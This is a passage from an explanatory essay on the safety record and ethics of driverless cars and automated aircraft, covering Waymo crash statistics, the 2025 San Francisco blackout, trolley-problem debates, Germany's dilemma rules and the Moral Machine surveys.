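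For emergencies, the breakdown by crash type is more useful than the total. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than the benchmark, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. In the IIHS sample, Waymo's car was in front in 13 of the 15 two-vehicle rear-end crashes, and a driver who is about to be hit from behind can do little. The intersection figure is more impressive, since other drivers cause many of those emergencies by running red lights or turning across traffic. But it reflects cautious habits, such as not entering on a late amber, as well as good reactions. Waymo's simulations of real fatal crashes are more direct evidence of how its software reacts. In them, the software avoided 82% of collisions that another driver had started.

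The company argues that its cars now have hundreds of human lifetimes of experience, and that they could not have such low crash rates if they failed in the difficult situations people face. The argument is persuasive for common emergencies, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car, because a fleet that covers millions of miles a week will meet many of them. It is much less persuasive for events that a city sees once in several years.

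### The San Francisco blackout

On the afternoon of 20 December 2025, the same day as the Autoland flight, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a junction with dead signals as an all-way stop, where drivers take turns, as the law requires of human drivers.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. But the software sometimes sent a request to a remote agent to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo had added these checks as a precaution when it had few cars, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time so many requests arrived together that a backlog formed, and cars waited in streets that were already jammed.

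SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, gave a harsher account. It said over 1,500 Waymo taxis stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes. Staff had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 instances, and police or fire crews removed at least two cars. Three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. The figure of 1,500 may count stalls rather than cars, with some cars stalling more than once, because Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) put the whole San Francisco fleet at about 1,000.

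Both sets of figures can be true, and together they suggest about one stall for every five dark signals crossed, though a car that stalled may have crossed the same signal later. That is a bad rate for a city, where a stalled car can hold up an ambulance.

A good rule produced this result because requests arrived faster than remote agents could answer them. Suppose, with invented figures, that agents can answer 100 requests a minute and normally receive 40, so each car gets a reply almost at once. If a blackout raises the number to 160, the queue grows by 60 a minute, and after ten minutes a new request waits six minutes. Stopped cars also block others, which may then need help too. Stanford CIS noted that some of the taxis were blocking one another, and that a company that treats each car separately may struggle to decide which one to move first.

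Outside experts initially told Axios that the blackout had probably cut the mobile network, and with it the cars' link to the agents. In its explanation, Waymo cited only the surge in requests. Its representatives gave the same reason at a city hearing in March 2026, where they apologised. They declined to say how long the cars had obstructed traffic. Waymo has since begun sending its cars information about regional power cuts so that they cross dark junctions with less hesitation.

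The conditions behind this failure were foreseeable. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, told Axios that it was "not an edge case", because California often loses power. Waymo had foreseen that signals might go dark and that its software might be uncertain how to handle them, but it overlooked how many cars would have this problem at once. Human drivers also made errors during the blackout, but each could decide what to do at a junction without waiting for somebody else.

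Almost none of this appears in the crash rates. A driverless taxi that delays an ambulance for 40 minutes without hitting anyone adds miles to the safety record but no crash.

### A child in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 on the morning of 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old who was crossing the middle of a street near her school in Santa Monica, California. She suffered minor injuries. Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Robotaxi Strikes Child Near Santa Monica Elementary School* (2026) reports that, according to Waymo, she came out suddenly from behind a double-parked SUV and the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before hitting her.

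If these speeds are right, the software reacted quickly. The speed at which a human driver would have hit the child depends on fractions of a second. If the car braked at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, it slowed from 17 to 6 miles per hour in about 3.6 metres. A driver travelling at the same speed who braked a quarter of a second later would have hit her at about 13 miles per hour, and one who braked half a second later would have hit her at the full 17.

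A careful person, however, might have been driving more slowly. NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, opened an investigation and noted that it was school drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. Many drivers would take that scene as a warning. Slowing down in anticipation can more than make up for slower reactions. On the same assumptions, a driver doing 10 miles per hour who braked half a second later than the software would have hit the child at about 2 miles per hour.

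The legal limit is in dispute. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car was probably breaking a 15 mph school limit moments before the crash, whereas NTSB's preliminary *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) refers to a limit of 25 mph. An extra 2 mph matters because braking distance grows with the square of speed. Slowing from 17 mph to 6, as the car did before it hit the child, takes a distance proportional to 17² − 6², or 253, while stopping from 15 mph takes one proportional to 15², or 225. A car doing 15 mph that braked equally hard from the same point would therefore have stopped just short of the child.

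This will appear in Waymo's statistics as one pedestrian crash with a minor injury, and the comparison with human drivers will probably still favour the company by a wide margin. The federal investigators are instead asking whether the car should have been driving differently before the child appeared.

### The missing denominator

Measuring how well crews or computers handle emergencies requires dividing their failures by all the emergencies they faced. Accident files record the failures, but the total number of emergencies is mostly missing, because there is no accident to investigate when a crew deals with a fault and lands on time.

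Accident statistics can make human judgement look worse than it is because they leave out the emergencies that people handle well. Suppose, with invented figures, that airline crews meet 10,000 malfunctions in a year and handle 99.9% of them safely. The other ten end in accidents, and investigators find human error in eight. A newspaper can then report that people cause 80% of accidents, and a reader may conclude that removing the people would prevent eight crashes in ten. But a computer that handled 99.5% of the same malfunctions safely would eliminate pilot error and still crash 50 aircraft.

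Investigators of the Air France 447 and Lion Air 737 MAX crashes found some of these missing cases, in which other crews had faced a similar fault and landed safely. Few people would have heard of those flights without the later crashes.

Some of the computers' successes also go unnoticed, such as when an autopilot corrects for a gust. With driverless cars, missing cases can also make the software look better than it is. When a remote agent helps a car out of trouble, the public record shows only uneventful miles. An airline's record of safe flights likewise doesn't separate the pilots' contribution from the automation's.

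### How many safe miles are enough

Companies can calculate deaths per mile driven, but deaths are so rare that even a long record without one proves little. According to the statistical rule of three, if an event has not happened in n trials, one can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/n.

The rule assumes that deaths occur independently at a true rate of r per mile. The chance of seeing none in n miles is then e^(−rn). The highest believable rate is the one at which a record with no deaths has a one-in-twenty chance. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 0.05 gives rn = 2.996, so r is about 3/n.

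Human drivers in America average roughly 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that they beat that rate, driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by the rate). If one death occurred, they would need about 435 million miles.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles should not be compared with the 275 million figure, though the two are close, because Waymo's published table does not show that its miles were free of deaths. Waymo includes fatal crashes in its category of serious injury or worse and does not list them separately. It says that it has not driven far enough for a statistically meaningful result on deaths alone.

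The IIHS sample contained no fatal crashes of driverless cars. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles. At that rate, Waymo's 50 million miles would have produced 1.1 fatal crashes on average, and a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had none about a third of the time. The absence of fatal crashes is therefore only weak evidence that the software was better than people at avoiding deaths. The evidence on injuries is much stronger because injury crashes are more common.

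### Averages and rare crises

The rule of three assumes that events are independent, but the cars' encounters with 7,000 dark signals during the blackout were not. The cars ran the same software and depended on the same agents, so they did well or badly together. As evidence of how the fleet copes with a citywide crisis, that Saturday was closer to one test than to 7,000, and the fleet handled it poorly.

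To show with 95% confidence that a driverless fleet fails in fewer than one citywide crisis in ten, a company would need its fleet to get through about 30 in a row without failing. If a city has one a year, that takes three decades, and by then engineers will have replaced the software many times. Unprecedented failures in airliners pose the same problem, and they are even rarer and more varied.

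A low average crash rate may also fail to show how badly a fleet performed in a crisis. For example, again with invented figures, a driverless fleet might prevent 800 injury crashes a year, but after an earthquake its cars might block ambulances, and 20 people might die as a result. The crash rate would change little, if at all. The fleet might still have done more good than harm over the year, and a city could reasonably want to keep it, but the city could not have used the crash record to predict the 20 deaths.

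Staged emergencies are a quicker source of evidence. Before the blackout, the law professor Matthew Wansley co-wrote a paper proposing that regulators require driverless-car companies to take part in simulated emergencies (quoted in Smart Cities Dive, 2025). Koopman wants proof that the cars could handle an earthquake (quoted in Insurance Journal, *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*). A drill is less realistic than a disaster, just as the A350 pilots' simulator was less realistic than a night flight over the Atlantic. But the organisers of a drill know how many cars took part and how many stalled, and they can repeat it after the company changes its software.

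## Arguments about machines making moral choices

Crash rates cannot show whom a car should put at risk when someone will probably be hurt whatever it does. Keeling (2019) discusses such a case in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*. A driverless car is crossing a two-lane bridge when a bus in the other lane swerves in front of it. The car can brake and hit the bus, or swerve and hit the side of the bridge. Braking would probably cause minor injuries to several bus passengers, while swerving would probably injure the car's only passenger badly.

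People can disagree about whether software could choose the right action in an emergency, and also about whether it should make the choice at all. For example, a car that chose between two actions by tossing a coin would do the right thing half the time, but most people would still object to it.

### Whether anyone can write the rules down

Codifiability is the claim that rules stated in advance can fully capture right action. If the claim is false, and a machine can only follow such rules, the machine will sometimes act wrongly no matter how carefully people program it.

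In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), the philosopher John McDowell uses the example of kindness to argue against the idea that morality can be codified in rules. He argues that a truly kind person pays attention to other people's feelings but also notices when another person's rights matter more. Kindness therefore requires a sense of fairness and, by the same reasoning, every other virtue. McDowell concludes that a good person has a single sensitivity to what situations require, which works rather like perception. He thinks that however subtle the rules are, cases "would inevitably turn up" in which applying them mechanically seemed wrong.

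Under traffic law, for example, drivers should not cross a solid centre line, but most people would want a car to cross it if a child fell off a bicycle just ahead and the other lane was empty. A programmer can add that exception, and then an exception to it for when a motorcycle is overtaking, but if McDowell is right, the list of exceptions will never be complete.

Jonathan Dancy, another philosopher, argues that the same fact can count in favour of an action in one situation and against it in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a funny remark, where the humour may be a reason to make it or to keep quiet. Similarly, a pedestrian who looks straight at an approaching car has probably seen it, which is usually a reason to drive on. But if the pedestrian is a police officer standing in the lane, the same look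 is a reason to stop. Software that gave each fact a fixed weight would get one of these two driving cases wrong.

Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, objects that Dancy's examples are not ultimate reasons. A funny remark is worth making because people enjoy it, and at a funeral they would not. Some deeper reasons seem to count the same way in every situation, such as the fact that an action would make an animal suffer. Injury to a person seems to be another, since it is hard to think of a traffic situation in which it would not count against a manoeuvre. But a programmer who accepts this still has to decide how much weight to give each injury.

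The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser used the doubts about codifiability to argue against autonomous weapons. According to a 2015 post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, they reason that a machine can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement can be codified, and since it cannot be, machines cannot exercise it. The post rejects the first premise as too strong, because programmers can have a machine infer its own principles from a large set of examples.

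This is a good reply, but the programmers may then be unable to say which principles the machine has learned. McDowell illustrates the difficulty with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. Someone who is told to keep adding 2 gets every number right up to 1,000, then continues with 1,004 and 1,008. His earlier answers did not prove that he was following the rule everyone had in mind. A neural network could likewise choose well in 10,000 simulated crashes and badly in the next. People could in theory surprise us like this too, but their similar upbringings and needs give us some reason to expect them to carry on as others would.

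A car's rules also don't have to capture all of morality. The encyclopedia distinguishes principles that explain why actions are right from principles that guide people, and a guide can be useful without being complete. A rule to protect people before property would settle many of the choices a car is likely to face. Written rules also make behaviour predictable. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Ethics without Principles* quotes Dancy's reply that we can rely on people to do mostly the right thing without principles. That is plausible for people, but a cyclist has much less reason to trust unfamiliar software. She may be safer beside a car with public rules that are occasionally wrong than beside one whose rules nobody can state.

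### Acting for moral reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser have a second argument, which would apply even to a machine that always did the right thing. They compare such a machine to a sociopathic soldier who attacks only legitimate targets but is unmoved by anyone's suffering. Many people would be uneasy about an army of these soldiers, even if its record were perfect. A machine is also unmoved by suffering, so even when it acts rightly, it doesn't act for moral reasons. The philosophers accept that much better results could outweigh this objection, so they don't treat it as grounds for an absolute ban.

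Philosophical Disquisitions illustrates how strong that opposing consideration can be. Suppose a soldier with sound moral judgement picks the wrong target 20% of the time because he is slow or misreads the scene, while a machine that does not act for moral reasons does so 5% of the time. Choosing the soldier means 15 more wrong targets in every 100 decisions. It would be hard to justify this to the additional victims by saying the soldier acted for the right reasons.

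The post also separates mistakes of fact, mistakes of moral judgement and mistakes in carrying out a sound decision. The Uber software in Tempe made a mistake of fact when it failed to predict that Elaine Herzberg would keep crossing. A computer that makes fewer mistakes of fact and timing than a person could therefore save lives overall even if its moral judgement were worse.

A panicking driver may not act for moral reasons either. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp note in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) that human drivers don't calculate risks in such moments and act mainly on instinct. If a driver on the bridge swerves before she has time to think, replacing her with software doesn't remove any moral deliberation.

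This reply is weaker against McDowell, because his good person doesn't deliberate either. In his account, a brave person sees what the situation requires and doesn't see the danger to himself as a reason to run away. A driver who instantly steers away from a child may be showing good character in the same way. But a frightened driver may also steer away from whatever is nearest, and few drivers have practised doing anything better. The reply also doesn't apply to an airline crew with several minutes to consider who might be hurt.

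Programmers have far more time than a driver or a crew, so they can spend months on a rule for the bridge, consult other people, publish it and correct it after criticism. The car's action then rests on human reasons, even though the car has none of its own. But programmers have to decide without knowing the details of the particular case, which is McDowell's objection again. Planning ahead also makes the decision more serious, because a company that programs a car to swerve into a cyclist has chosen that response deliberately, as a policy, while people readily forgive a driver who does the same in a panic.

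TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview with the business ethicist Christoph Lütge, has the headline "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies". They probably can't avoid it entirely. If they write no rule for the bridge, the car's ordinary braking and steering routines will still determine who gets hurt, though at least without singling anyone out.

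### Responsibility gaps

A responsibility gap occurs when no person can fairly be held responsible for a harm because a machine made the choice that caused it. Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004, and Robert Sparrow made the best-known argument about such gaps in 2007. Sparrow imagined an autonomous weapon that kills a civilian by mistake. The programmers could not have predicted what it would do, the commander did not choose the target, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Sparrow concluded that nobody could fairly be blamed and that armies should therefore not use such weapons. The same argument applies to a driverless taxi that kills a cyclist.

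The crash in Tempe doesn't fit this argument, because investigators found fault with both the operator and Uber. There would be a real gap in responsibility only if everyone involved had done their job properly and the software had still caused a harm that nobody could reasonably have foreseen.

Human driving has gaps of this kind too. If a careful driver has a first epileptic seizure at the wheel and kills someone, nobody is to blame, and few people conclude that driving should be illegal. A taxi company with a large fleet, however, can be almost certain that its cars will eventually kill someone, even if it cannot predict how. It also profits from the fleet, so it seems fair to make it pay whether or not it did anything wrong.

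German law already works roughly like this. The German parliament's research service lists strict liability for a car's keeper, who has to pay for harm the car causes even when not at fault (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages, 2026). This compensates victims, but a bereaved family may also want someone to admit having done wrong.

The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that military robots able to make moral distinctions should also be able to interpret and respond to people's expressions of blame. A driverless taxi could conceivably do the same, but the company writes the software for the whole fleet, so blaming the company would probably prevent more crashes than blaming one taxi. Designers can also aim for meaningful human control, which requires that a system respond to human reasons and that its actions be traceable to a person who understands it.

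### Whether trolley problems are relevant to cars

In the philosopher Philippa Foot's trolley problem, a trolley's brakes fail, and the driver can stay on the track and kill five workmen or turn onto another track and kill one. Philosophers have invented many variants, and *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (Nyholm, 2023) describes an ongoing dispute over whether these cases help with driverless cars. Noah Goodall gave early examples of dilemmas that cars might face, but later urged researchers to turn from trolley problems to risk management.

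Cars may never face such choices. *Never Mind the Trolley* (Himmelreich, 2018) identifies a tension in the assumptions behind trolley cases. In Keeling's summary, a car going slowly enough to make a meaningful choice probably won't be in a dilemma, while a car going too fast to avoid one probably won't have enough control to choose.

Rough arithmetic supports this for slower roads. Suppose a car can brake at 7 metres per second squared, or move 2.5 metres sideways in one second by accelerating sideways at 5 metres per second squared. At 10 metres per second (22 miles per hour), it needs about 7 metres to stop and 10 to swerve, so it can always stop if it has room to swerve. At 20 metres per second, it needs about 29 metres to stop and only 20 to swerve. If a person steps out between 20 and 29 metres ahead, the car cannot stop in time but can still steer towards something else, though it has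 less than half a second to choose. The two distances are equal at 14 metres per second, or about 31 miles per hour. On these figures, Himmelreich is right about many city streets, but cars on faster roads could face a real choice.

Keeling argues that trolley cases would be useful even if they never happened. He compares them to the ideal gas law, which assumes particles that take up no space. No such gas exists, but the law still shows how pressure and temperature affect real gases. A trolley case can similarly isolate one factor and show whether it matters.

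Keeling imagines a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A driverless car could brake and let the motorcyclist hit the crowd, or accelerate into him, which would kill him and save the pedestrians. If only the amount of harm mattered, the car would have to run him over. Keeling thinks the car is allowed to brake, because killing someone is worse than letting people die. Foot drew a similar distinction to explain why a surgeon may not kill one patient to give organs to five others, although the driver of a runaway trolley may steer it away from five people and towards one.

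Keeling uses the example against a paper by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, who call avoiding harm the "main safety goal" of any driver. His criticism is a little unfair, since a main goal need not be the only one. But the example shows that a car programmed only to minimise deaths could deliberately run people over.

Another objection, from Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids, is that everyone in a trolley case knows what will happen, whereas a car has to deal with probabilities. Keeling replies that the car needs values as well as probabilities, and that trolley cases help people decide on the values. The car can then list the possible outcomes of each action, multiply each outcome's value by its probability and choose the action with the highest total. Keeling's definition of an outcome includes whether the car killed someone or only let them die.

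The reply is sound but incomplete, because some moral disagreements are about risk itself. One person's certain death and a 1% risk of death for each of 100 people both amount to one expected death, yet many people would think them very different. A case with only certain outcomes cannot show how much that difference matters.

People who agree about the trolley problem may still disagree about driverless cars. Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, argues that a driverless car should not swerve to avoid someone in its path unless it can do so without putting others at risk, even if it is right to divert the trolley. He bases this on how morality and the law divide responsibility among road users. The rule is easy to program and makes the car's behaviour easy to predict, but it would sometimes lead to more injuries.

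Himmelreich also objects that trolley cases present a political problem as a moral one. People who disagree about ethics have to share the roads, so they need a fair way to agree on rules for cars. Zenzic, a British organisation that promotes self-driving vehicles, worries that an obsession with trolley problems could delay technology that would save many lives. Such a delay would be harmful, but engineers still have to choose how their cars distribute risk, even when no crash is imminent.

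### Spreading risk in ordinary driving

A car overtaking a cyclist beside oncoming traffic has to choose its position in the lane. Moving left reduces the risk to the cyclist but increases it for passengers and oncoming drivers. Usually nobody is hurt, but over millions of such manoeuvres the choice affects who gets injured.

Geisslinger and colleagues, at the Technical University of Munich, wrote a planner that makes this choice explicitly. It generates many possible paths and calculates each road user's risk on each path by multiplying the probability of a collision by the harm it would cause. The researchers scored harm from 0 to 1 using factors such as speed, mass and angle of impact, which they related to serious injuries in American crash data. They deliberately excluded age and gender.

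The planner then looks for paths that stay within a maximum acceptable risk. If there are any, it also considers travel time and comfort. Otherwise it considers only a risk cost, which is a weighted sum of three terms with a correction for responsibility:

- total risk, measured as the average risk per road user;
- inequality, the average difference in risk between pairs of road users;
- the worst case, the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely it is.

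The planner selects the path with the lowest cost and repeats the process at the next time step.

Suppose a driverless car is overtaking a cyclist when an oncoming van drifts across the centre line. Every path exceeds the acceptable risk. The car can stay on its line, with a 10% chance of hitting the van, or move towards the cyclist, with a 4% chance of hitting her. These figures are invented.

| | Stay on line | Move towards cyclist |
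|---|---|---|
| Passenger's risk | 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.020 | 0 |
| Van driver's risk | 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.020 | 0 |
| Cyclist's risk | 0 | 0.04 × 0.8 = 0.032 |
| Average risk | 0.0133 | 0.0107 |
| Average difference | 0.0133 | 0.0213 |
| Greatest possible harm | 0.2 | 0.8 |

If the planner minimises only total risk, the car moves towards the cyclist. If the designers also give inequality half as much weight as total risk, staying scores 0.0200 and moving scores 0.0213. The planner picks the lower score, so the car stays on its line. The choice changes once the weight on inequality passes one third of the weight on total risk.

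The worst-case term has an even larger effect because it ignores probability. If inequality has no weight, a worst-case weight of less than half a percent of the total-risk weight is enough to keep the car on its line. Equal weights therefore don't give the three terms equal influence. Geisslinger and colleagues include an exponent that can shrink the worst-case term, but squaring the harms in this example leaves the gap between them at 0.6.

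The correction for responsibility makes the planner give less weight to risks faced by people who caused the danger. If the designers halve the van driver's risk because he crossed the line, the average risk of staying falls to 0.0100, and staying becomes the better choice on total risk alone. The researchers say this correction should never lead the planner to increase a responsible person's risk for no benefit. However, their printed formula divides the total risk by the number of road users but doesn't divide the correction. With three road users and any reduction of more than a third, adding to the van driver's risk would lower the calculated cost. Dividing both terms would fix this. Outsiders can find this error because the formula is public, but nobody can inspect a frightened driver's reflexes the same way.

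The researchers ran the planner with equal weights in 2,000 simulated scenarios and compared it with a selfish version, which considered only the car's own risk. Their planner greatly reduced the highest risks to pedestrians and cyclists, while the car's own highest risks stayed about the same. In the simulated crashes, however, the total harm to people outside the car was similar for both versions, which the researchers attribute partly to the small number of crashes. They left out the responsibility correction because the simulated traffic did not react to the car.

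They also didn't recommend particular weights, and wrote that society should agree on them. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) proposes a planner that can switch between different road users' perspectives when minimising risk. This lets people see what each perspective leads to, but someone still has to pick one before the car goes on the road.

### Germany's rules for dilemma cases

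Germany has gone further than most countries in setting official limits on these choices. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), appointed by the transport minister, consisted of fourteen philosophers, lawyers, theologians, engineers and consumer advocates, including Lütge. According to iMOVE Australia, a transport research centre, the commission put human life before property and ruled out any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution when an accident is unavoidable. A car that cannot avoid hitting either a child or an older person must therefore not choose between them by age.

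The ban can make predictions of harm less accurate, because an older person is more likely to die from the same impact. A planner that used age to minimise expected deaths would steer towards the younger person. Germany's commission accepted this loss of accuracy to treat people equally, as did Geisslinger and colleagues when they left age out of their planner. Their planner does separate pedestrians and cyclists from people inside vehicles. This seems compatible with the ban, because cycling is an activity rather than a personal feature of the kind the commission listed.

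Basing such choices on the number of people harmed is more controversial. Engineering News' *What’s right and what’s wrong in a world where machines drive us* reports that the commission thought general programming to reduce the number of injuries could be justifiable. *Tod durch Algorithmus?* (von Ungern-Sternberg, 2019) explains that German lawyers find such choices difficult because human dignity forbids treating a person as a mere object or a replaceable quantity, and all people have equal worth. Letting algorithms decide who lives or dies could suggest that the state values some lives less than others.

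A general rule is easier to defend than a decision about particular people. Before a crash, nobody knows whether they will be in the larger or the smaller group, so a rule that spares the larger group lowers the average person's risk. But motorcyclists usually ride alone, so the rule would tend to protect them less than families in cars.

Germany passed its law on autonomous driving in 2021. The federal government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, aimed to let driverless vehicles move from trials to regular operation. The law requires these vehicles to have an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority. If the vehicle cannot avoid endangering one life or another, the system may not weigh those lives by personal characteristics. The law makes the commission's ban binding but doesn't specify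 whether a car should spare the larger group.

### A pilot steering away from houses

People often praise pilots who steer a failing aircraft away from houses. Such a pilot has to choose who will be in danger, as the car on the bridge does. In Foot's terms, the pilot resembles the trolley driver because she already controls a vehicle that may kill people and must choose between harming more people and harming fewer.

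A pilot flying alone risks only her own life. People may accept a danger for themselves that they could not fairly impose on somebody else, which is why we call her choice heroic. A driverless car has no life to risk and can only put its passengers in danger. Geisslinger and colleagues cite research suggesting that passengers would have an incentive to choose cars that protect them whatever happens to other people. An airline captain's position is between the two, because she shares the danger with passengers who did not choose it.

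In an emergency landing, the interests of the people on board and on the ground often coincide, since open ground or water is usually better for both than a built-up area. The captain of US Airways 1549 probably didn't have to weigh one group's safety against the other's, because the river was the best choice for everyone.

In other cases they conflict. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a damaged airliner carries 155 people. Trying to reach a runway beyond a town has a 70% chance of saving everyone and a 30% chance of killing all 155 plus 50 people in the town. Landing in a field would kill 60 of those on board and nobody else. Trying for the runway has 46.5 expected deaths on board, so the passengers would prefer it. Including the town, the total is 61.5, slightly more than the field's 60.

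A captain in this position would make the same kind of choice as the car's software, but she could look at the town, consider how far to trust the 70% estimate, and decide without putting a number on the lives below. A computer could instead make the choice using harm scores like those the NASA planner gave each square of New York. Its designers would have to decide beforehand whether a death on the ground counts the same as a death on board.

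## Surveys and tests of moral preferences

Someone has to choose the values that a car or a landing planner uses when it cannot protect everybody. One way is to ask the public. Psychologists have done this for cars on a very large scale, and researchers now put the same dilemmas to language models.

### The car people approve of but would not buy

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys about driverless cars that might have to sacrifice their passengers. The researchers recruited Americans through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and paid them 25 cents each. The six samples total 1,928 people.

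| Survey | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | Is it more moral to kill one passenger than ten pedestrians? | 76% agreed |
| 2 | 451 | Should the car kill its passenger to save a single pedestrian? | 23% approved |
| 3 | 259 | How likely are you to buy the car, imagining a relative on board? | Median 50 out of 100 if it protects passengers, 19 if it minimises deaths |
| 4 | 267 | How many of 100 points would you give a car that kills its passenger to save ten people? | Median 50 for morality, 33 for buying it |
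| 5 | 376 | Should the law enforce such sacrifices? | Average agreement below the midpoint in every scenario |
| 6 | 393 | How likely are you to buy the car, with and without such a law? | Median 21 with the law, 59 without |

Bonnefon and his colleagues call this a social dilemma. Most people would like others to ride in cars that minimise deaths, but would prefer their own car to protect them. A government could solve the problem by requiring every car to minimise deaths, but respondents disliked that idea and said they would be less likely to buy a regulated car.

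Such a law could therefore lead to more deaths by delaying a safer technology. Suppose, with invented figures, that driverless cars would prevent 1,000 deaths a year and that the law would prevent another 10 a year. If the law delayed the cars by one year, it would take 100 years to prevent as many deaths as the delay had caused.

This argument assumes that people would act as they said. They rated the cars after imagining a crash in which the car might kill them, but buyers don't usually imagine such a crash when choosing a car. Passengers in a driverless taxi don't buy the car at all, and may never ask how it handles dilemmas. Bonnefon and colleagues accept that the gap reflects early opinion and may not last. *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) cites the contradiction in people's answers as a reason to be cautious about drawing early conclusions from public surveys.

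### Forty million decisions

The same three researchers then joined a much larger project. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.6 million decisions that people in 233 countries and territories made on a website. About 2.3 million people took part, according to Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*, so each made roughly 17 decisions on average.

Each dilemma shows a driverless car with two possible outcomes, and the visitor has to pick one. In one example the brakes have failed. If the car stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills the man, woman and boy inside.

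A session has 13 dilemmas. One is entirely random, and the other 12 test six features of the potential victims, with two dilemmas each for species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status. The website also randomly varies who dies if the car does nothing, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally.

This random variation lets the researchers measure the effect of each factor separately. For age, they subtract the probability that visitors spared the older group from the probability that they spared the younger one. Other features, such as legal crossing, are about equally common in both groups, so their effects cancel out. The difference in probabilities, called the average marginal component effect, was 0.49 for age. One of the two groups always survives, so the two probabilities add up to 1, which means visitors spared the younger group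 about 74.5% of the time and the older group about 25.5%.

An average like this can hide disagreement. The effect would be about 0.49 whether every visitor spared the young three times out of four, or three-quarters of visitors always spared them and the rest never did. A government would find it much harder to satisfy the public in the second case.

Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. They had weaker preferences for sparing women over men, fit people over overweight people, and executives over homeless people.

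Awad and colleagues then grouped 130 countries by how similar their preferences were. The Western group includes North America and much of Europe. The Eastern group includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. The Southern group consists of Latin America, France and some countries with French influence. The preference for the young was weakest in the Eastern group and strongest in the Southern one. Visitors from the Southern group also had a weaker preference for humans over pets and a stronger preference for women. A country needed only 100 respondents to be included, so some national figures are rough.

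### Objections to the Moral Machine

The visitors chose to take part, so they may not represent their countries. A huge sample doesn't fix this. If the website attracted unusually many young people, millions more visitors would make the results more precise but leave them skewed towards young people's views. Awad and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but reply that the differences between countries match known cultural patterns. They add that their sample probably resembles the people who will use driverless cars first. That may be true of passengers, but pedestrians will encounter these cars whether or not they are interested in technology.

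Like the trolley problem, the dilemmas leave out uncertainty about who will live or die. They also assume that the car always identifies people correctly, which the Uber software in Tempe failed to do. The researchers concede that their assumptions are unrealistic, but say they needed them to keep the project manageable.

In a further reply to Inside Science, Awad pointed out that ordinary driving spreads risk between cyclists and passengers, which he calls the "statistical trolley problem". These trade-offs are real, but people may judge them differently when no crash is imminent. Someone who would save a child rather than an old man might still object to a car that always drove a little closer to old people.

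The most damaging criticism of the Moral Machine is that it forces a choice, so a visitor who thinks a car should ignore age cannot express that view. For *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) ran several studies with a revised format and concluded that the apparent wish to treat lives unequally came from the Moral Machine's trolley-style design.

Awad and his colleagues note that visitors could still ignore age in the original format by following a simple rule, such as always letting the car go straight on. Anyone who did so would add nothing to the age effect on average, because the website decides at random which group is in the way. But visitors had to think of that rule themselves, whereas an explicit option for equal treatment would suggest the idea to them.

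Both findings may be accurate. A person could want cars to ignore age as a general policy and still choose to save a boy over an old man when told that one of them must die. Lawmakers are choosing a policy, so they should give more weight to surveys that let people ask for equal treatment.

Even a perfect survey could not show that a popular preference is right. The philosophers Lazar and Klein (2018) made this objection in *Why we need more than just data to create ethical driverless cars* when the results came out. For example, the preference for saving high-status people was stronger in countries with greater economic inequality, so a car programmed to follow it would reproduce that inequality in crashes. Awad and colleagues agree that policymakers need not follow public opinion, but they warn that a government which gives children no special protection, as Germany's rules require, should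 expect a strong backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child.

### Language models face the same dilemmas

In a study published in 2024, Kazuhiro Takemoto, a researcher in Japan, gave Moral Machine dilemmas to a few language models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) extended the test to 75 model versions, most of them released in 2024 or 2025, from families including GPT, Claude, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek.

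For each model, he calculated the nine effects that Awad and his colleagues had calculated for people. He then measured the distance between the two sets of numbers by squaring the nine differences, adding them up and taking the square root. A distance of zero would mean the model's answers matched the human averages exactly.

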